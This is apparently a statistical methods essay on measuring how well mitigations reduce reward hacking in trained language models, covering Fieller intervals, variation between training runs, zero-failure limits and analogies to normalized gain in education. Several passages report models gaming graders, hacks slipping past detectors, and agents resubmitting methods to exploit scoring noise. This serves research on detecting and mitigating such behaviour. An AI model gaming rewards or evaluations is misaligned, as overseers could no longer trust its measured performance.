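Fieller's method sometimes gives an unbounded interval, but a method that always gives a finite one can't guarantee its coverage. Gleser and Hwang (1987) proved in *The Nonexistence of 100(1 − α)% Confidence Sets of Finite Expected Diameter* that, for a broad class of problems, no interval can have both a finite expected length and a guaranteed coverage above zero. For ratios, this means that the actual coverage of a method that never gives an unbounded interval can fall arbitrarily close to zero, whatever its stated coverage.

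Suppose a mitigation truly improves performance by 2 points. R is 200 if the true gap is 0.01 points and −200 if it is −0.01 points. With standard errors of 1 point, the data would look the same in both cases, so a method with 95% coverage would usually have to include both values. As the true gap shrinks toward zero, the two values move apart without limit, and any method that always gives a finite interval will eventually miss at least one of them most of the time.

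More data reduce the range of gaps for which this happens but don't eliminate it. Hwang and Liu (1992), in *Existence and nonexistence theorems of finite diameter sequential confidence regions*, point out that the minimum coverage is zero for any fixed sample size, even for intervals whose coverage is correct in the limit of infinite data. The proof relies on true gaps arbitrarily close to zero, so it doesn't apply if researchers know beforehand that the gap exceeds some minimum.

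The delta method's coverage also falls short in less extreme conditions. *Sample Splitting as an M-Estimator with Application to Physical Activity Scoring* (Kravitz, Carroll and Ruppert, 2019) simulated a related problem with samples of 25 to 500. In its linear model, delta-method intervals reached about 95% coverage only with samples of more than 250.

Unbounded intervals are still awkward to report. Schweder and Hjort cite an economic study of Norway that estimated the weight of interest rates relative to exchange rates. The weight could not be negative, and its 95% interval ran from zero to infinity. They call it "an embarrassing conceptual problem" that an interval covering every possible value should have a confidence of 95% instead of 100%. Franz mentions a proposal to report 100% confidence whenever the interval excludes nothing. The 95% is how often the method's intervals contain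 the true value over many experiments, including those where the interval covers every possible value.

When a quantity has natural limits, researchers can cut its interval off there. *Measured or Real?* (2026) does this for a corrected correlation, which must lie between −1 and 1, and uses the whole range whenever the quadratic equation has no bounded solution. Its 90% intervals contained the true value in at least 95% of simulated runs. But with very unreliable measurements, they averaged about 1.9 wide out of a possible 2, so they excluded almost no values. R has no such limits, so researchers should not cut its interval off at 0 or 1.

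### What happens if only bounded intervals are published

If R is reported only when Fieller's interval is bounded, the coverage of the reported intervals can be much lower than 95%. The 95% coverage includes the unbounded sets, most of which contain the true value. *Conditional coverage probability of confidence intervals in errors-in-variables and related models* (Tsao, 1998) showed that the minimum coverage among the finite intervals alone can be zero, which confirmed Jerzy Neyman's conjecture about Fieller's method.

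The cause is a selection effect. With standard errors of 1 point, the interval is bounded only if the measured gap is larger than 2.8 points in either direction. Suppose the true gap is 0.5 points and the mitigation's true effect is to add 2 points, so R is 4. The interval is then bounded in only about 6% of repetitions. In all of these, the measured gap is by chance more than five times the size of the true gap, so the estimate of R is much too small or has the wrong sign. Fewer than half of the bounded intervals contain the true value, 4.

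The distortion is less severe if the true solve rates are those of Task B. The interval is then bounded in 56% of repetitions, and about 95% of the bounded intervals contain the true R of 0.67. But researchers don't know the true gap, and the intervals are most distorted when the gap is smallest.

Other procedures with a preliminary test have the same weakness. *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments* (2026) examines experiments in which each person receives more than one treatment and the effect of one may carry over to the next. If researchers first test for carryover and choose their analysis based on the result, the final 95% interval contains the true value less than 95% of the time. Coverage returns to 95% only when the carryover is large enough for the test to detect reliably.

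The earlier check on the gap is also a preliminary test, and a task with a small true gap can pass it by luck. New baseline runs remove the effect of that luck, but only if the researchers publish whatever interval they get, even an unbounded one.

An interval for one mitigation also doesn't account for how the researchers chose it. Chen and colleagues warn that their AI agents' best result is biased upward because it is the highest of roughly 150 scored methods. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope that noise would raise its score. Retraining the chosen method with new seeds and calculating R only from those runs would remove this bias.

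### A procedure to code

The following steps work for task performance and for hack rates, as long as the averages are close to normal.

1. For each condition, calculate the average over runs and its standard error, which is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of runs.
2. Set q to 1.96 if there are many runs. With few runs, use the corresponding value from Student's t distribution, which allows for the uncertainty in the standard errors.
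3. Calculate a, b and c from the formulas above without rounding them.
4. If a is positive, report the interval from [b − √(b² − ac)]/a to [b + √(b² − ac)]/a.
5. If a is negative and b² − ac is positive, calculate the same two numbers and report that the data exclude only the values between them.
6. If a and b² − ac are both negative, report that the data exclude no value of R.
7. In every case, give U, L and M with their standard errors, and check that L is the better baseline, since a gap in the wrong direction can also produce a bounded interval.

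Tasks A and B can serve as tests of the code, which should return 0.32 to 0.97 for Task A and −0.70 to 3.98 for Task B. Rounding a, b and c to two decimals changes the upper limit for Task B to 3.97.

Whether an interval is bounded can depend on the choice of q. With five runs in each condition and a common estimate of their variation, there are 12 degrees of freedom and q is 2.18. The interval for Task A then widens to [0.28, 1.01]. In Task B, the gap of 2.12 standard errors is no longer significant, and the interval includes every value of R.

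## Few runs, all-or-nothing outcomes and hack rates near zero

Fieller's method assumes that the averages behind R are approximately normally distributed. This is often untrue of average hack rates from only a few training runs, because half of the responses from one run may be hacks while another run with the same mitigation has almost none. Researchers can miss this variation between runs if they calculate the uncertainty from the number of responses instead of the number of runs.

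### Why the run is the unit of evidence

In the December 2025 benchmark, the three runs of each condition produced 3,390 responses to the test problems in total. With a penalty and a 90% accurate detector, the average hack rate was 15%. If the responses were independent, the standard error would be √(0.15 × 0.85 / 3,390), or 0.6 percentage points, and the 95% interval would run from about 14% to 16%.

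But only one of the three runs learned to hack. If the other two stayed at zero, the three hack rates were 0%, 0% and 45%. Their standard deviation is 26 points, so the standard error of the average is 26/√3 = 15 points, about 25 times the first figure. Six independent responses would estimate the average about as precisely as these 3,390 do.

For n runs with m responses each, the variance of the average hack rate is roughly

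s_b²/n + s_w²/(nm)

where s_b is the standard deviation between the runs' true hack rates and s_w is the standard deviation of single responses within a run. Grading more responses reduces only the second term, which is already tiny here. Even with ten times as many responses, the standard error would still be 15 points.

A developer can use a model's responses to measure very precisely how often it hacks, which is what they need to know before releasing it. But a claim that a mitigation works is about models that nobody has trained yet. For that claim, each training run is a single observation, because all of its responses come from the same trained model. Wong and colleagues similarly call some of their p-values approximate because responses from the same run are not independent.

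The December 2025 benchmark tests for success with a t-test across problems, which doesn't account for this. A significant result suggests that these three models would also differ from the baseline models on other problems of the same kind, but it doesn't show how a fourth run would turn out.

Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, describe how overlooking variation between runs misled them. They fine-tuned language models to reason in Greek and spent weeks trying to improve the test scores with better training data. Then they retrained one configuration, changing only the random seed, and got scores of 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. This 7.7-point range was larger than any effect of data or training method they had measured, and it overturned five conclusions they had already written down. A test of this size implies a margin of error of 3.4 points, but that covers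 only the choice of test questions, not variation between runs.

They also calculated how many runs they would have needed. To detect a true difference Δ at the 5% level with 90% probability, each condition needs about

n = 2 × ((1.96 + 1.28) × s / Δ)²

runs, where s is the standard deviation between runs. With s at 4.4 points, their largest effect of 6.3 points would have required about 11 runs per condition, and an effect of 3.2 points about 40. They could afford neither. Even these numbers are rough, because three runs put s anywhere from 2.3 to 27.7 points.

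The spread between runs also depends on which outcome is measured. In the same three runs, 10%, 41% and 3% of answers lacked the requested format, but all three models almost always reasoned in Greek. Researchers therefore can't use the spread in task performance to estimate the spread in hack rates.

### Runs that hack and runs that don't

In most of the mitigated runs in the December 2025 benchmark, either the mitigation suppressed hacking completely or hacking reached 40% to 60% of responses. An average of 15% over three runs is still a valid estimate of the expected hack rate, but probably none of those runs had a hack rate near 15%.

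The run that hacked despite the 90% detector shows how such a split can arise. Around step 50, a few hacks slipped past the detector and received the full 3.5 points. This briefly raised the average reward for hacks above the average for all responses, so training made hacking more frequent. By about step 100, hacks made up 20% of responses and the detector was catching 90% of them, as expected. But a hack still averaged 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8 points, compared with 0.5 for an honest answer that failed, so hacking remained the better option on problems the model couldn't solve. A run in which no hacks slip through early may never reach this stage, so chance early in training can decide the final result.

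Other abilities can also be all-or-nothing. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin et al., 2025) examines abilities that seem to appear suddenly as models get larger. It finds that performance can form two separate clusters across random seeds, and that a gradual change in the probability of landing in the better cluster can produce a sudden jump. A mitigation may similarly make a run less likely to hack without changing how much a hacking run hacks.

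Some training is less erratic. *PolyPythias* (2025) compared fifty pretraining runs of small language models, ten for each of five sizes, and found that training was generally similar across seeds, apart from some outliers. In Wong and colleagues' biography task, where hacking grows gradually, the ten loophole-free runs average 0.49 for correctness, with a standard error of 0.02. This implies a standard deviation of about 0.06 between runs, so the average describes a typical run fairly well.

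When runs split into two groups, comparisons between mitigations depend on very few events. In the December 2025 benchmark, which ran five detector settings with three seeds each, hacking rose above 20% in 4 of 15 runs with screening and 1 of 15 with a penalty. Two of the four screening failures involved the language model judge and one involved the probe. If the two methods were equally reliable, a difference at least this large would still occur about a third of the time, according to Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts. The benchmark also found no significant relation between a detector's accuracy and the amount of hacking, but with only five runs above 20%, it could easily have missed one.

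The results for inoculation prompting varied even more. Some runs ended with little hacking, while in others the model learned to hack almost completely. Three runs are too few to estimate how often each outcome occurs.

### Ten runs instead of three

With ten runs per condition instead of three, Wong and colleagues could report the share of runs that end in hacking, which estimates the probability that the mitigation fails in a given run. A developer who trains one final model may find this probability more useful than an average over ten models, particularly because a real loophole may be unknown and it may be hard to notice when a model exploits it.

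The change matters most for screening with a perfect detector. In the December 2025 benchmark, none of the three screening runs hacked, and R for the average hack rate was 0.99. In the follow-up, four of the ten screening runs hacked, as did all ten unmitigated runs. If none of the loophole-free runs hack, R for the share of runs that hacked is (4 − 10) / (0 − 10) = 0.6.

One reason may be that the new runs were twice as long, since hacking had been rising slowly in the earlier ones. But the earlier result could also have been luck. If each run has a 40% chance of hacking, three runs will all stay clean 22% of the time (0.6³).

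Even ten runs per condition leave a lot of uncertainty. Six of ten unmitigated runs hacked on easier training problems, compared with ten of ten on the standard problems. These counts alone are only weak evidence that easier problems help (Fisher's exact test, p = 0.09). The timing is stronger evidence, because hacking began about 70 steps later on the easier problems (p < 0.001). Extending the clean runs to 800 steps changed almost nothing, so they were not just slow to start hacking.

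Reducing each run to yes or no discards this kind of information. This is reasonable when the runs form two clear groups, but the step at which hacking takes over is also worth recording. For runs in which the model never hacks, researchers can record the length of the run. They can then analyze all the times with survival analysis, which allows for events that haven't happened by the end of a study.

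### What zero hacking runs can show

Suppose none of a mitigation's runs hack. If the true probability that a run hacks is p, the chance of seeing no hacking in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, set this chance equal to α, the accepted error rate, and solve for p. The upper confidence limit is then

1 − α^(1/n)

With α at 0.05, this is a one-sided 95% limit. A two-sided 95% interval allows a 2.5% error at each end, so its upper limit uses 0.025 instead. For three clean runs out of three, that limit is 1 − 0.025^(1/3) = 0.71, so the result is compatible with a mitigation that fails more often than it works. For ten clean runs out of ten, the limit is 0.31.

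The rule of three approximates the one-sided limit as 3/n, where n is the number of runs. The approximation is close when n is large because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. It isn't suitable for three runs, where it gives a limit of 100%. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of methods in drug safety, the rule first appeared in the medical literature in 1975, and regulators now recommend it for side effects that never occurred in a drug's trials.

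| Runs, none hacking | Rule of three | Exact limit, one-sided | Exact limit, two-sided | Wilson limit, two-sided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100% | 63% | 71% | 56% |
| 5 | 60% | 45% | 52% | 43% |
| 10 | 30% | 26% | 31% | 28% |
| 30 | 10% | 10% | 12% | 11% |
| 60 | 5% | 5% | 6% | 6% |

The last column uses the Wilson interval, an approximation that the next part explains.

These limits weaken any claim of complete mitigation. In the December 2025 benchmark, the penalty with a probe had a hack rate of 0%, so its R was 1. But three clean runs can't rule out the possibility that 71% of runs would fail. If a failed run hacks in about 50% of its responses, as in the benchmark's other breakouts, the expected hack rate would then be about 35%. With an unmitigated rate of 79%, R would be only 0.55. Ten clean runs would raise the lowest plausible R to about 0.8.

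Fieller's interval doesn't show any of this uncertainty. If every mitigated run and every loophole-free run has a hack rate of exactly 0%, then s_M and s_L are both zero, and the three coefficients a, b and c are equal. Both ends of the interval are then exactly 1, even after only three runs.

Three runs per condition are also too few for a comparison of mitigated and unmitigated runs to reach significance at the 5% level with Fisher's exact test. Even if all three unmitigated runs hack and none of the three mitigated runs do, the two-sided p-value is 0.1. The minimum is four runs per condition, and the result is then significant only if every run in one condition hacks and none in the other does.

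When no runs have failed, the 71% upper limit is the highest failure rate still compatible with the results, not an estimate of how often the mitigation fails. The limit can seem too pessimistic, and the drug safety review mentions a similar complaint that the rule of three can give a side effect nobody has seen a higher frequency than its true one. Researchers can also narrow the interval by pooling runs from similar conditions. Across all five detector settings, one of 15 penalty runs hacked, which gives an exact interval from 0.2% to 32%. However, pooling these runs assumes that a detector with 50% accuracy protects as well as a perfect one. Pooling only the settings in which no run hacked would be cherry-picking.

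Researchers can also use the formula to decide how many runs to train. Carter and Woolson give the example of cisplatin, a cancer drug that causes permanent hearing loss in up to 31% of patients. If seven patients also receive a protective treatment and none of them lose hearing, a researcher can be 90% confident that the rate with the treatment is below 31%. By the same calculation, showing with 95% confidence that the hack rate is below 20% takes 14 runs with no hacking. A limit of 10% takes 29 such runs, and a limit of 5% takes 59. A run with a probe in the December 2025 benchmark cost about $60, so 59 runs would cost about $3,500. Training that many runs is affordable for a small model but not for a leading one.

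A count of zero also depends on how hard the researchers looked. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends asking how thorough the methods for detecting harm were, how many patients a study included, and how long it followed them. The equivalent questions for a mitigation are how the researchers identified hacks, how many models they trained, and for how many steps.

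*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) tests MONA, a training method that rewards an agent for actions an overseer approves of, rather than for the later results of those actions. In a small simulated task, the study found no hacking when a learned model provided the approval. But most of its conditions had only one seed, and after a single run without hacking, the two-sided 95% confidence interval for the share of runs that hack still extends up to 97.5%. Training lasted at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original work. The study notes that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack, so the absence of hacking may partly reflect too little training.

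### Error bars for small samples

The usual 95% confidence interval for a proportion p from n observations, called the Wald interval, is p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). Its width is zero if p is 0 or 1. If p is close to either value, the interval can extend below 0 or above 1.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, tested how well this and other methods work for small evaluations of language models. They simulated 80,000 evaluations with 3, 10, 30 or 100 questions each and counted how often the intervals contained the model's true accuracy. The usual 95% interval contained it 92.5% of the time with 100 questions, and less often with fewer. Bootstrap intervals also contained it less than 95% of the time. The bootstrap has the same problem with zeros, because resampling a set of zeros always gives zeros.

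They recommend two alternatives. One is a Bayesian interval that starts by treating every accuracy between 0% and 100% as equally likely. Applied to runs, it has an upper limit of 60% after three clean runs and 28% after ten. The other is the Wilson interval, which asks which true values of p are compatible with the observed proportion, much as Fieller's method does for ratios. Its ends are

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

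where z is 1.96. With no hacking runs, the upper end simplifies to z²/(n + z²). *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026), a study of agents that pass benchmark tasks without earning it, chose Wilson intervals because its groups of tasks were small and many of its rates were close to zero.

The exact interval, which Clopper and Pearson introduced in 1934, comes directly from the binomial distribution. It guarantees at least 95% coverage but is often wider than necessary, so Bowyer and colleagues prefer the Wilson interval. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance* (2026) compared these methods and found that the Wilson interval's coverage was usually within 2.5 percentage points of 95% but fell to 89% in the worst case, with a sample of 11. It describes the exact interval's extra width as a modest drawback.

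With three runs, the Wilson interval can do even worse. If 6% of runs truly hack, all three will be clean 83% of the time, and the interval will contain the true value. But a single hacking run moves the lower end to just above 6%, so the coverage is only 83%. Exact intervals are therefore the safer choice for a claim that a mitigation prevents hacking. With ten or more runs, the choice matters less:

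| Coding task in the follow-up | Runs that hacked | Exact 95% interval | Wilson 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mitigation, standard problems | 10 of 10 | 69% to 100% | 72% to 100% |
| No mitigation, easier problems | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% | 31% to 83% |
| Screening, perfect detector | 4 of 10 | 12% to 74% | 17% to 69% |

These methods assume independent observations, which is reasonable for separately trained runs but not for a single model's responses. If one model gives ten answers to each of 113 problems and none are hacks, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 3/1,130, or 0.3%, on that model's hack rate. If its ten answers to the same problem are always alike, there are only 113 independent observations, and the limit is 2.7%. In Bowyer and colleagues' simulations of such grouped questions, even the standard correction for grouping gave intervals that were too narrow when samples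 were small. Only a Bayesian model of the groups had the right coverage at every sample size.

### Plotting and resampling whole runs

With three to ten runs per condition, a figure can show every run as a dot, so readers can see whether an average of 15% comes from three similar runs or from one that failed. Curves of the hack rate during training are also useful because they show whether a run that ended at 1% was stable or still rising.

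If the dots form two groups, researchers can report the share of runs above a threshold. They should choose the threshold before they see the results and state it, because shares based on different criteria are not strictly comparable. For example, the December 2025 benchmark counted runs above 20% as breakouts, while the follow-up counted runs in which hacks outnumbered correct answers. When most runs are either near zero or above 40%, any threshold between 5% and 40% gives nearly the same share. If moving the threshold changes the share a lot, the outcome isn't really all-or-nothing, and the average with its standard error between runs is a better summary.

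A threshold can also hide early signs of hacking. In the December 2025 benchmark, screening with a perfect detector had no run above 20%, even though its hack rate was slowly rising. The highest hack rate of any single run is therefore worth reporting alongside the share of runs above the threshold.

For averages and for R, a bootstrap should resample whole runs, each with all of its responses, separately for every condition. Resampling single responses would bring back the misleading standard error of 0.6 points. With hack rates of 0%, 0% and 45%, resampling the runs gives an average of 0% in 8 of the 27 possible draws, 15% in 12, 30% in 6 and 45% in 1, so the 95% interval is 0% to 45%. The width of this interval reflects how little three runs show, but the bootstrap can't produce outcomes that never occurred. If all three runs are clean, every resample is clean too, and only an exact or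 Bayesian interval for the share of runs that hack will show the remaining uncertainty.

With a fixed budget, it's usually better to train more models and grade fewer responses from each. In the 90% detector condition, grading one answer per problem instead of ten would have left the standard error almost unchanged. But new seeds vary only the random parts of training, such as problem order, so even sixty clean runs of Qwen3-4B on one coding task would not show that the mitigation works for another model or another loophole.

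## What educational testing learned from ceilings and normalized gain

Training more models makes solve rates more precise, but it doesn't help if the test problems are too easy or too hard to tell the models apart. Education researchers have long faced the same difficulty, because one exam often has to measure students of very different ability. Physics teachers also use a measure called normalized gain, which has the same form as R and shares some of its weaknesses.

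### When a test stops registering differences

Two students who answer all 20 questions on an arithmetic test correctly get the same mark, even if one could have solved much harder problems. This loss of information when many scores are at or near the maximum is called a ceiling effect. A floor effect is the same loss near the minimum, for example when a small model fails nearly every problem whether or not it has improved.

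A ceiling can make groups that learned the same amount appear to have learned different amounts. Suppose a course would raise any student's score by 15 points on a test with enough hard questions. A class that starts at 60% rises to 75%, but a class that starts at 92% can gain at most 8 points and so appears to have learned less. A ceiling can also hide a difference, since two classes that both average 99% may differ greatly in what they know beyond the test.

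Scores also vary less near the top or bottom of the scale. The standard deviation of a single pass-or-fail answer is 50 percentage points for a model that solves half of its problems, but only 10 for one that solves 99%. With 1,000 independent answers per model, a gap between 97% and 99% is 3.2 standard errors, while a gap between 50% and 52% is only 0.9. A task can therefore pass a check on the precision of its baseline gap even if the result depends on a handful of hard problems.

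Pass rates cause a related problem because they change only when students cross the pass mark. Ho and Reardon, in *Estimating Achievement Gaps from Test Scores Reported in Ordinal "Proficiency" Categories*, give an example from Alabama. Between 2005 and 2007, the gap between White and Black fourth-graders' average reading scores fell from 32.0 to 25.6 points. The gap in the share of students who reached the "Basic" level also fell, by 5.5 percentage points, but the gaps at the higher "Proficient" and "Advanced" levels grew by 1.5 and 1.3 percentage points. Those gaps could have grown without the best Black students falling further behind. When both groups improve, more students cross a high mark in the group that had more students just below it.

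If a coding problem counts as solved only when the code passes every test, it has a pass mark too. A mitigation's effect in percentage points then depends partly on how many problems the model was already close to solving.

### How ceilings distort teacher ratings

Some school systems rate teachers by "value added", meaning how much their students' scores exceed what earlier scores and background would predict. Koedel and Betts (2009), in *Value-Added to What?*, tested how ceilings affect these ratings. They started with the math scores of 30,354 San Diego fourth-graders, taught by 596 teachers, on a test that showed no sign of a ceiling. They then imposed artificial ceilings and rated the teachers again under each one. A ceiling at the 75th percentile, for example, gave every student above that point the same score.

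| Percentile of the ceiling | Skewness of scores | Correlation with the original ratings | Share of variance in ratings due to estimation error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ceiling | 0.17 | 1 | 11% |
| 90th | −0.25 | 0.98 | 11% |
| 75th | −0.64 | 0.94 | 13% |
| 50th | −1.31 | 0.85 | 17% |
| 33rd | −2.00 | 0.77 | 24% |

Skewness measures how lopsided a distribution is. It becomes negative when scores pile up at the top, so Koedel and Betts suggest it as a simple check for ceilings.

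Teachers' ratings changed little even when a quarter of the students had the maximum score. Under the most severe ceiling, however, only 49% to 56% of the teachers originally in the top fifth stayed there, depending on the statistical model, and 14% to 17% fell out of the top two fifths. Ratings fell most for teachers at more advantaged schools, because their students had the least room to improve. Such ceilings occur in practice, as on a Texas test of basic skills whose fourth-grade mathematics scores had a skewness of −2.08 in 2002.

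This problem was almost invisible in one common summary, the typical difference between teachers measured in standard deviations of student scores. That difference was 0.24 without a ceiling and 0.23 with the most severe one, because the ceiling had reduced both the differences between teachers and the spread of scores used as the denominator. R can look plausible for the same reason when a ceiling has compressed both M − U and L − U.

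Statistical corrections recover some of the loss. In a simpler analysis that rated schools instead of teachers, Koedel and Betts used a tobit model, which treats a maximum score as "at least this high". This raised the correlation with the original ratings from 0.78 to 0.90 under the most severe ceiling. But they had imposed the ceiling themselves and knew exactly where it was. Real tests often have no sharp cutoff, and the earlier scores used to calculate the ratings have ceilings too. Koedel and Betts therefore recommend finding a different test if the ceiling is severe.

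For a mitigation experiment, this means checking the solve rate on each problem before training any mitigated models. Harder problems will help more than a correction if the loophole-free model solves most of the problems on every attempt, and easier problems will help more if all the models fail most of them.

### Normalized gain in physics courses

In 1972, the economist Frank Gery proposed measuring an educational method by how much of the gap to a perfect score it closes. The measure became standard in physics education after Hake (1998), in *Interactive-engagement versus traditional methods*, used it to compare introductory mechanics courses. With test scores in percent before (pre) and after (post) a course, the normalized gain is

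g = (post − pre) / (100 − pre)

Normalized gain, g, is the recovered fraction with the first test score as U, the second as M and a perfect score as L. A class that improves from 40% to 70% has gained 30 of the 60 percentage points available, so g is 0.5.

Hake wanted to compare courses whose students started with very different levels of knowledge. He collected results from 62 courses with 6,542 students, most of whom took the Force Concept Inventory, a multiple-choice test of Newtonian mechanics. Average starting scores ranged from 18% to 71%. Courses with higher starting scores tended to gain fewer points (a correlation of −0.49) but still had higher final scores (+0.55), so neither measure allowed a fair comparison. The correlation between normalized gain (g) and the starting score was only +0.02.

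The 14 traditional courses, based mainly on lectures, had an average g of 0.23. The 48 courses in which students discussed problems and got immediate feedback averaged 0.48. Hake asked teachers to send in their data and acknowledged that this favored courses with good results. Even so, none of the 62 courses reached 0.7, his threshold for a high gain.

Later studies often found that g does depend on the starting score. *Interpreting FCI scores* (Coletta and Phillips, 2005) found a positive correlation between the two at three of four universities. *A comparison of normalized gain and Cohen's d for analyzing gains* (Nissen, Talbot and colleagues, 2016) found a correlation of 0.43 across 89 science and mathematics courses. The 2016 study also compared men and women in 43 courses, and the men started with higher scores in nearly all of them. Men improved more in 33 of these courses when measured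 by normalized gain, but in only 22 when measured by Cohen's d, which divides the improvement by the standard deviation of the scores.

Christman, Miller and Stewart (2024), in *Beyond normalized gain*, explain where such a dependence can come from. Solving the formula for the final score gives

post = 100g + (1 − g) × pre

For g to be the same at every starting score, the final scores must therefore lie on a straight line that ends at 100% for students who start at 100%. Scores from 4,409 students at one university followed a curve instead, approximately

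post = 14.4 + 1.86 × pre − 0.0104 × pre²

By this formula, students who start at 20% finish at about 47% (g = 0.34), while students in the same course who start at 50% finish at about 81% (g = 0.63).

The assumption can change which of two courses looks better. The average score at this university rose from 23% to 48%, a g of 0.32. At another university, students started at 43.5% and g was about 0.5. If the straight line were right, such students would have finished the first university's course at 62%, well below the 73% at the other university. The curve predicts 76%, which would make the first university's course slightly better. Cohen's d didn't solve the problem, because it rose and fell with the students' preparation from one semester to the next, as g did.

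The dispute continues. *Normalized gain* (McKagan, Sayre and Madsen, 2016), a guide for physics teachers, cites a large review of published results that found no correlation between g and starting scores. *Another reason why normalized gain should continue to be used* (2024) attributes the correlation to measurement error. For example, a lucky guess on the first test raises the starting score and lowers g, which creates a negative correlation even if all students learn at the same rate. This kind of error therefore doesn't explain the positive correlations.

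Comparing R across tasks relies on a similar assumption, because R ignores how wide the gap is. Researchers with many tasks can check whether R depends on the size of the problem by plotting it against the unmitigated result. They should use some of the unmitigated runs to calculate R and the rest for the plot's axis. Otherwise, when M is below L, an unmitigated result that is too low by chance will also make R too high, and the plot will show a relation that doesn't exist.

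### Averaging before or after dividing

Hake calculated a class's normalized gain, g, from the class averages. Another method is to calculate g for each student and average the results. Suppose one student improves from 20% to 60% and another stays at 90%. Their normalized gains are 40/80 = 0.5 and 0/10 = 0, which average 0.25. The class average rises from 55% to 75%, which gives a normalized gain of 20/45 = 0.44.

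The results differ because the class averages give more weight to students with more room to improve. In symbols, the gain from class averages is

Σ(post − pre) / Σ(100 − pre)

which equals the average of the individual gains with each student weighted by 100 − pre. In the example, the weights are 80 and 10.

Bao (2006), in *Theoretical comparisons of average normalized gain calculations*, found a difference of this kind in a real class of 105 students. The normalized gain g was 0.435 when calculated from class averages and 0.364 when calculated by averaging individual gains. Many students with medium or high starting scores had not improved or had done worse. In Bao's simulations of classes of 100 students, the average of individual gains was up to 19% higher or 22% lower than the gain from class averages, depending on which students improved most. The two usually agree more closely in practice.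 McKagan and colleagues report that most studies don't state which method they used, and that some print the formula for one and calculate the other.

Calculating R from solve rates averaged over all the test problems similarly weights each problem by its baseline gap. This is safer because R is undefined for any individual problem that both baseline models always solve or never solve.

However, an average doesn't show which problems account for the recovery. *A Framework for Characterizing Learning Contributions Across the Initial-Achievement Spectrum* (Zu, 2026) ranks students by starting score and plots how much of the total gain comes from the lowest 10%, 20% and so on. Researchers could rank test problems by how often the model solved them before training and plot the recovered performance in the same way. The plot might show that one mitigation with an R of 0.6 restores performance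 mainly on easy problems, while another with the same R restores it on all of them.

### Losses and normalized change

Normalized gain treats improvements and losses unequally. A student who rises from 90% to 95% has a g of 5/10 = 0.5, but one who falls from 95% to 90% has a g of −5/5 = −1. In a class of these two students, the average score stays at 92.5%, but the average of their gains is −0.25. Nissen and colleagues note that individual values can be as low as about −32 but never above 1. For a student with a perfect first score, the denominator is zero. *From Intuition to Understanding* (2025), a study of AI tutoring in physics, avoids these problems by using class averages, which are almost never close to 100% before a course.

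Marx and Cummings (2007), in *Normalized change*, proposed a different remedy. They divide an improvement by the largest possible improvement, as before, but divide a loss by the largest possible loss:

- c = (post − pre) / (100 − pre) if the score rises
- c = (post − pre) / pre if the score falls

Normalized change always lies between −1 and 1. The fall from 95% to 90% becomes −5/95 = −0.05 instead of −1. But the two students' average normalized change is now +0.22, even though the class average score hasn't changed. Near the top of the scale, random ups and downs can therefore look like progress. According to McKagan and colleagues, Marx and Cummings consider it an advantage that gains count for more than losses.

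On a single task, R doesn't have this asymmetry, because the denominator is the same whether the mitigation helps or harms. In the invented Task A, where the unmitigated model solves 12% of problems and the loophole-free model solves 20%, a mitigated result of 17% gives an R of 0.625 and a result of 7% gives −0.625. Dividing the loss by its largest possible value would change the second figure to −5/12, or about −0.42, and make harm look smaller than an equal benefit. R would also no longer be linear in M, which Fieller's interval relies on.

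A net improvement can also hide losses. Miller, Lasry and colleagues (2010) point out in *Losing it* that normalized gain assumes no right answers become wrong after a course. An improvement of 5 points in Task A could mean that the mitigated model newly solves 5% of the problems and loses none, or that it newly solves 9% and loses 4%. Some apparent losses will be due to chance, so researchers need several answers to each problem before concluding that the mitigation has damaged an ability.

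### Percent of maximum, log-odds and item response models

**Percent of maximum possible** puts tests with different scales on a common one:

100 × (score − minimum) / (maximum − minimum)

If the lowest possible score is set to 0% and the highest to 100%, a rating of 4 on a scale from 1 to 5 becomes 75%. This method assumes that the endpoints mean the same thing on every test and that equal differences in score represent equal differences in what the test measures. The official endpoints are often the wrong ones. Guessing alone gives an expected score of 20% on the Force Concept Inventory, so 20% is a more sensible minimum than zero. Learning Subwiki's *Normalized gain score* recommends using the score that experts reliably achieve as the maximum. The loophole-free result has a similar role in R.

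This conversion only shifts and stretches the scale, so it leaves R unchanged. It also can't undo a ceiling effect, since students with equal scores still have equal scores afterward.

**Log-odds** are one way to stretch the ends of the scale. Ng (1991), in *Equivalent changes/differences for percentages and probabilities*, argues that equal differences can't represent equivalent changes on a scale that stops at 0 and 1. The log-odds of a solve rate p, ln(p / (1 − p)), have no upper or lower limit.

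Suppose the unmitigated model solves 90% of the problems, the mitigated model 97% and the loophole-free model 99%. R is 7/9 = 0.78 in percentages, but 0.53 in log-odds, where the three results are 2.20, 3.48 and 4.60. The first figure is right for counting solved problems, since the mitigation restored 7 of the 9 lost percentage points. The second suits a claim about underlying ability, provided equal steps in log-odds represent equal steps in ability.

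The log-odds version of R is more sensitive to errors in L. If the loophole-free model had solved 99.5%, the log-odds R would fall from 0.53 to 0.41, and the ordinary R only from 0.78 to 0.74. At 100%, the log-odds are infinite. In Task A, which is far from the top of the scale and has a narrow gap, the choice of scale matters much less, with an R of 0.67 in log-odds and 0.625 in percentages.

**Item response models** also take into account that some problems are harder than others. In the simplest, the Rasch model, the probability that a student of ability θ solves a problem of difficulty b is

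1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − b)))

In a Rasch model, the probability of a correct answer is 50% when a student's ability equals the question's difficulty, and it approaches 100% as ability increases. Ability and difficulty are on the same unbounded scale, and the model estimates them together from all the answers. Researchers also use Rasch models to measure learning outside physics, for example in *Comparing the Weighted Gain Score and a Rasch-Based Approach*, a study of medical education.

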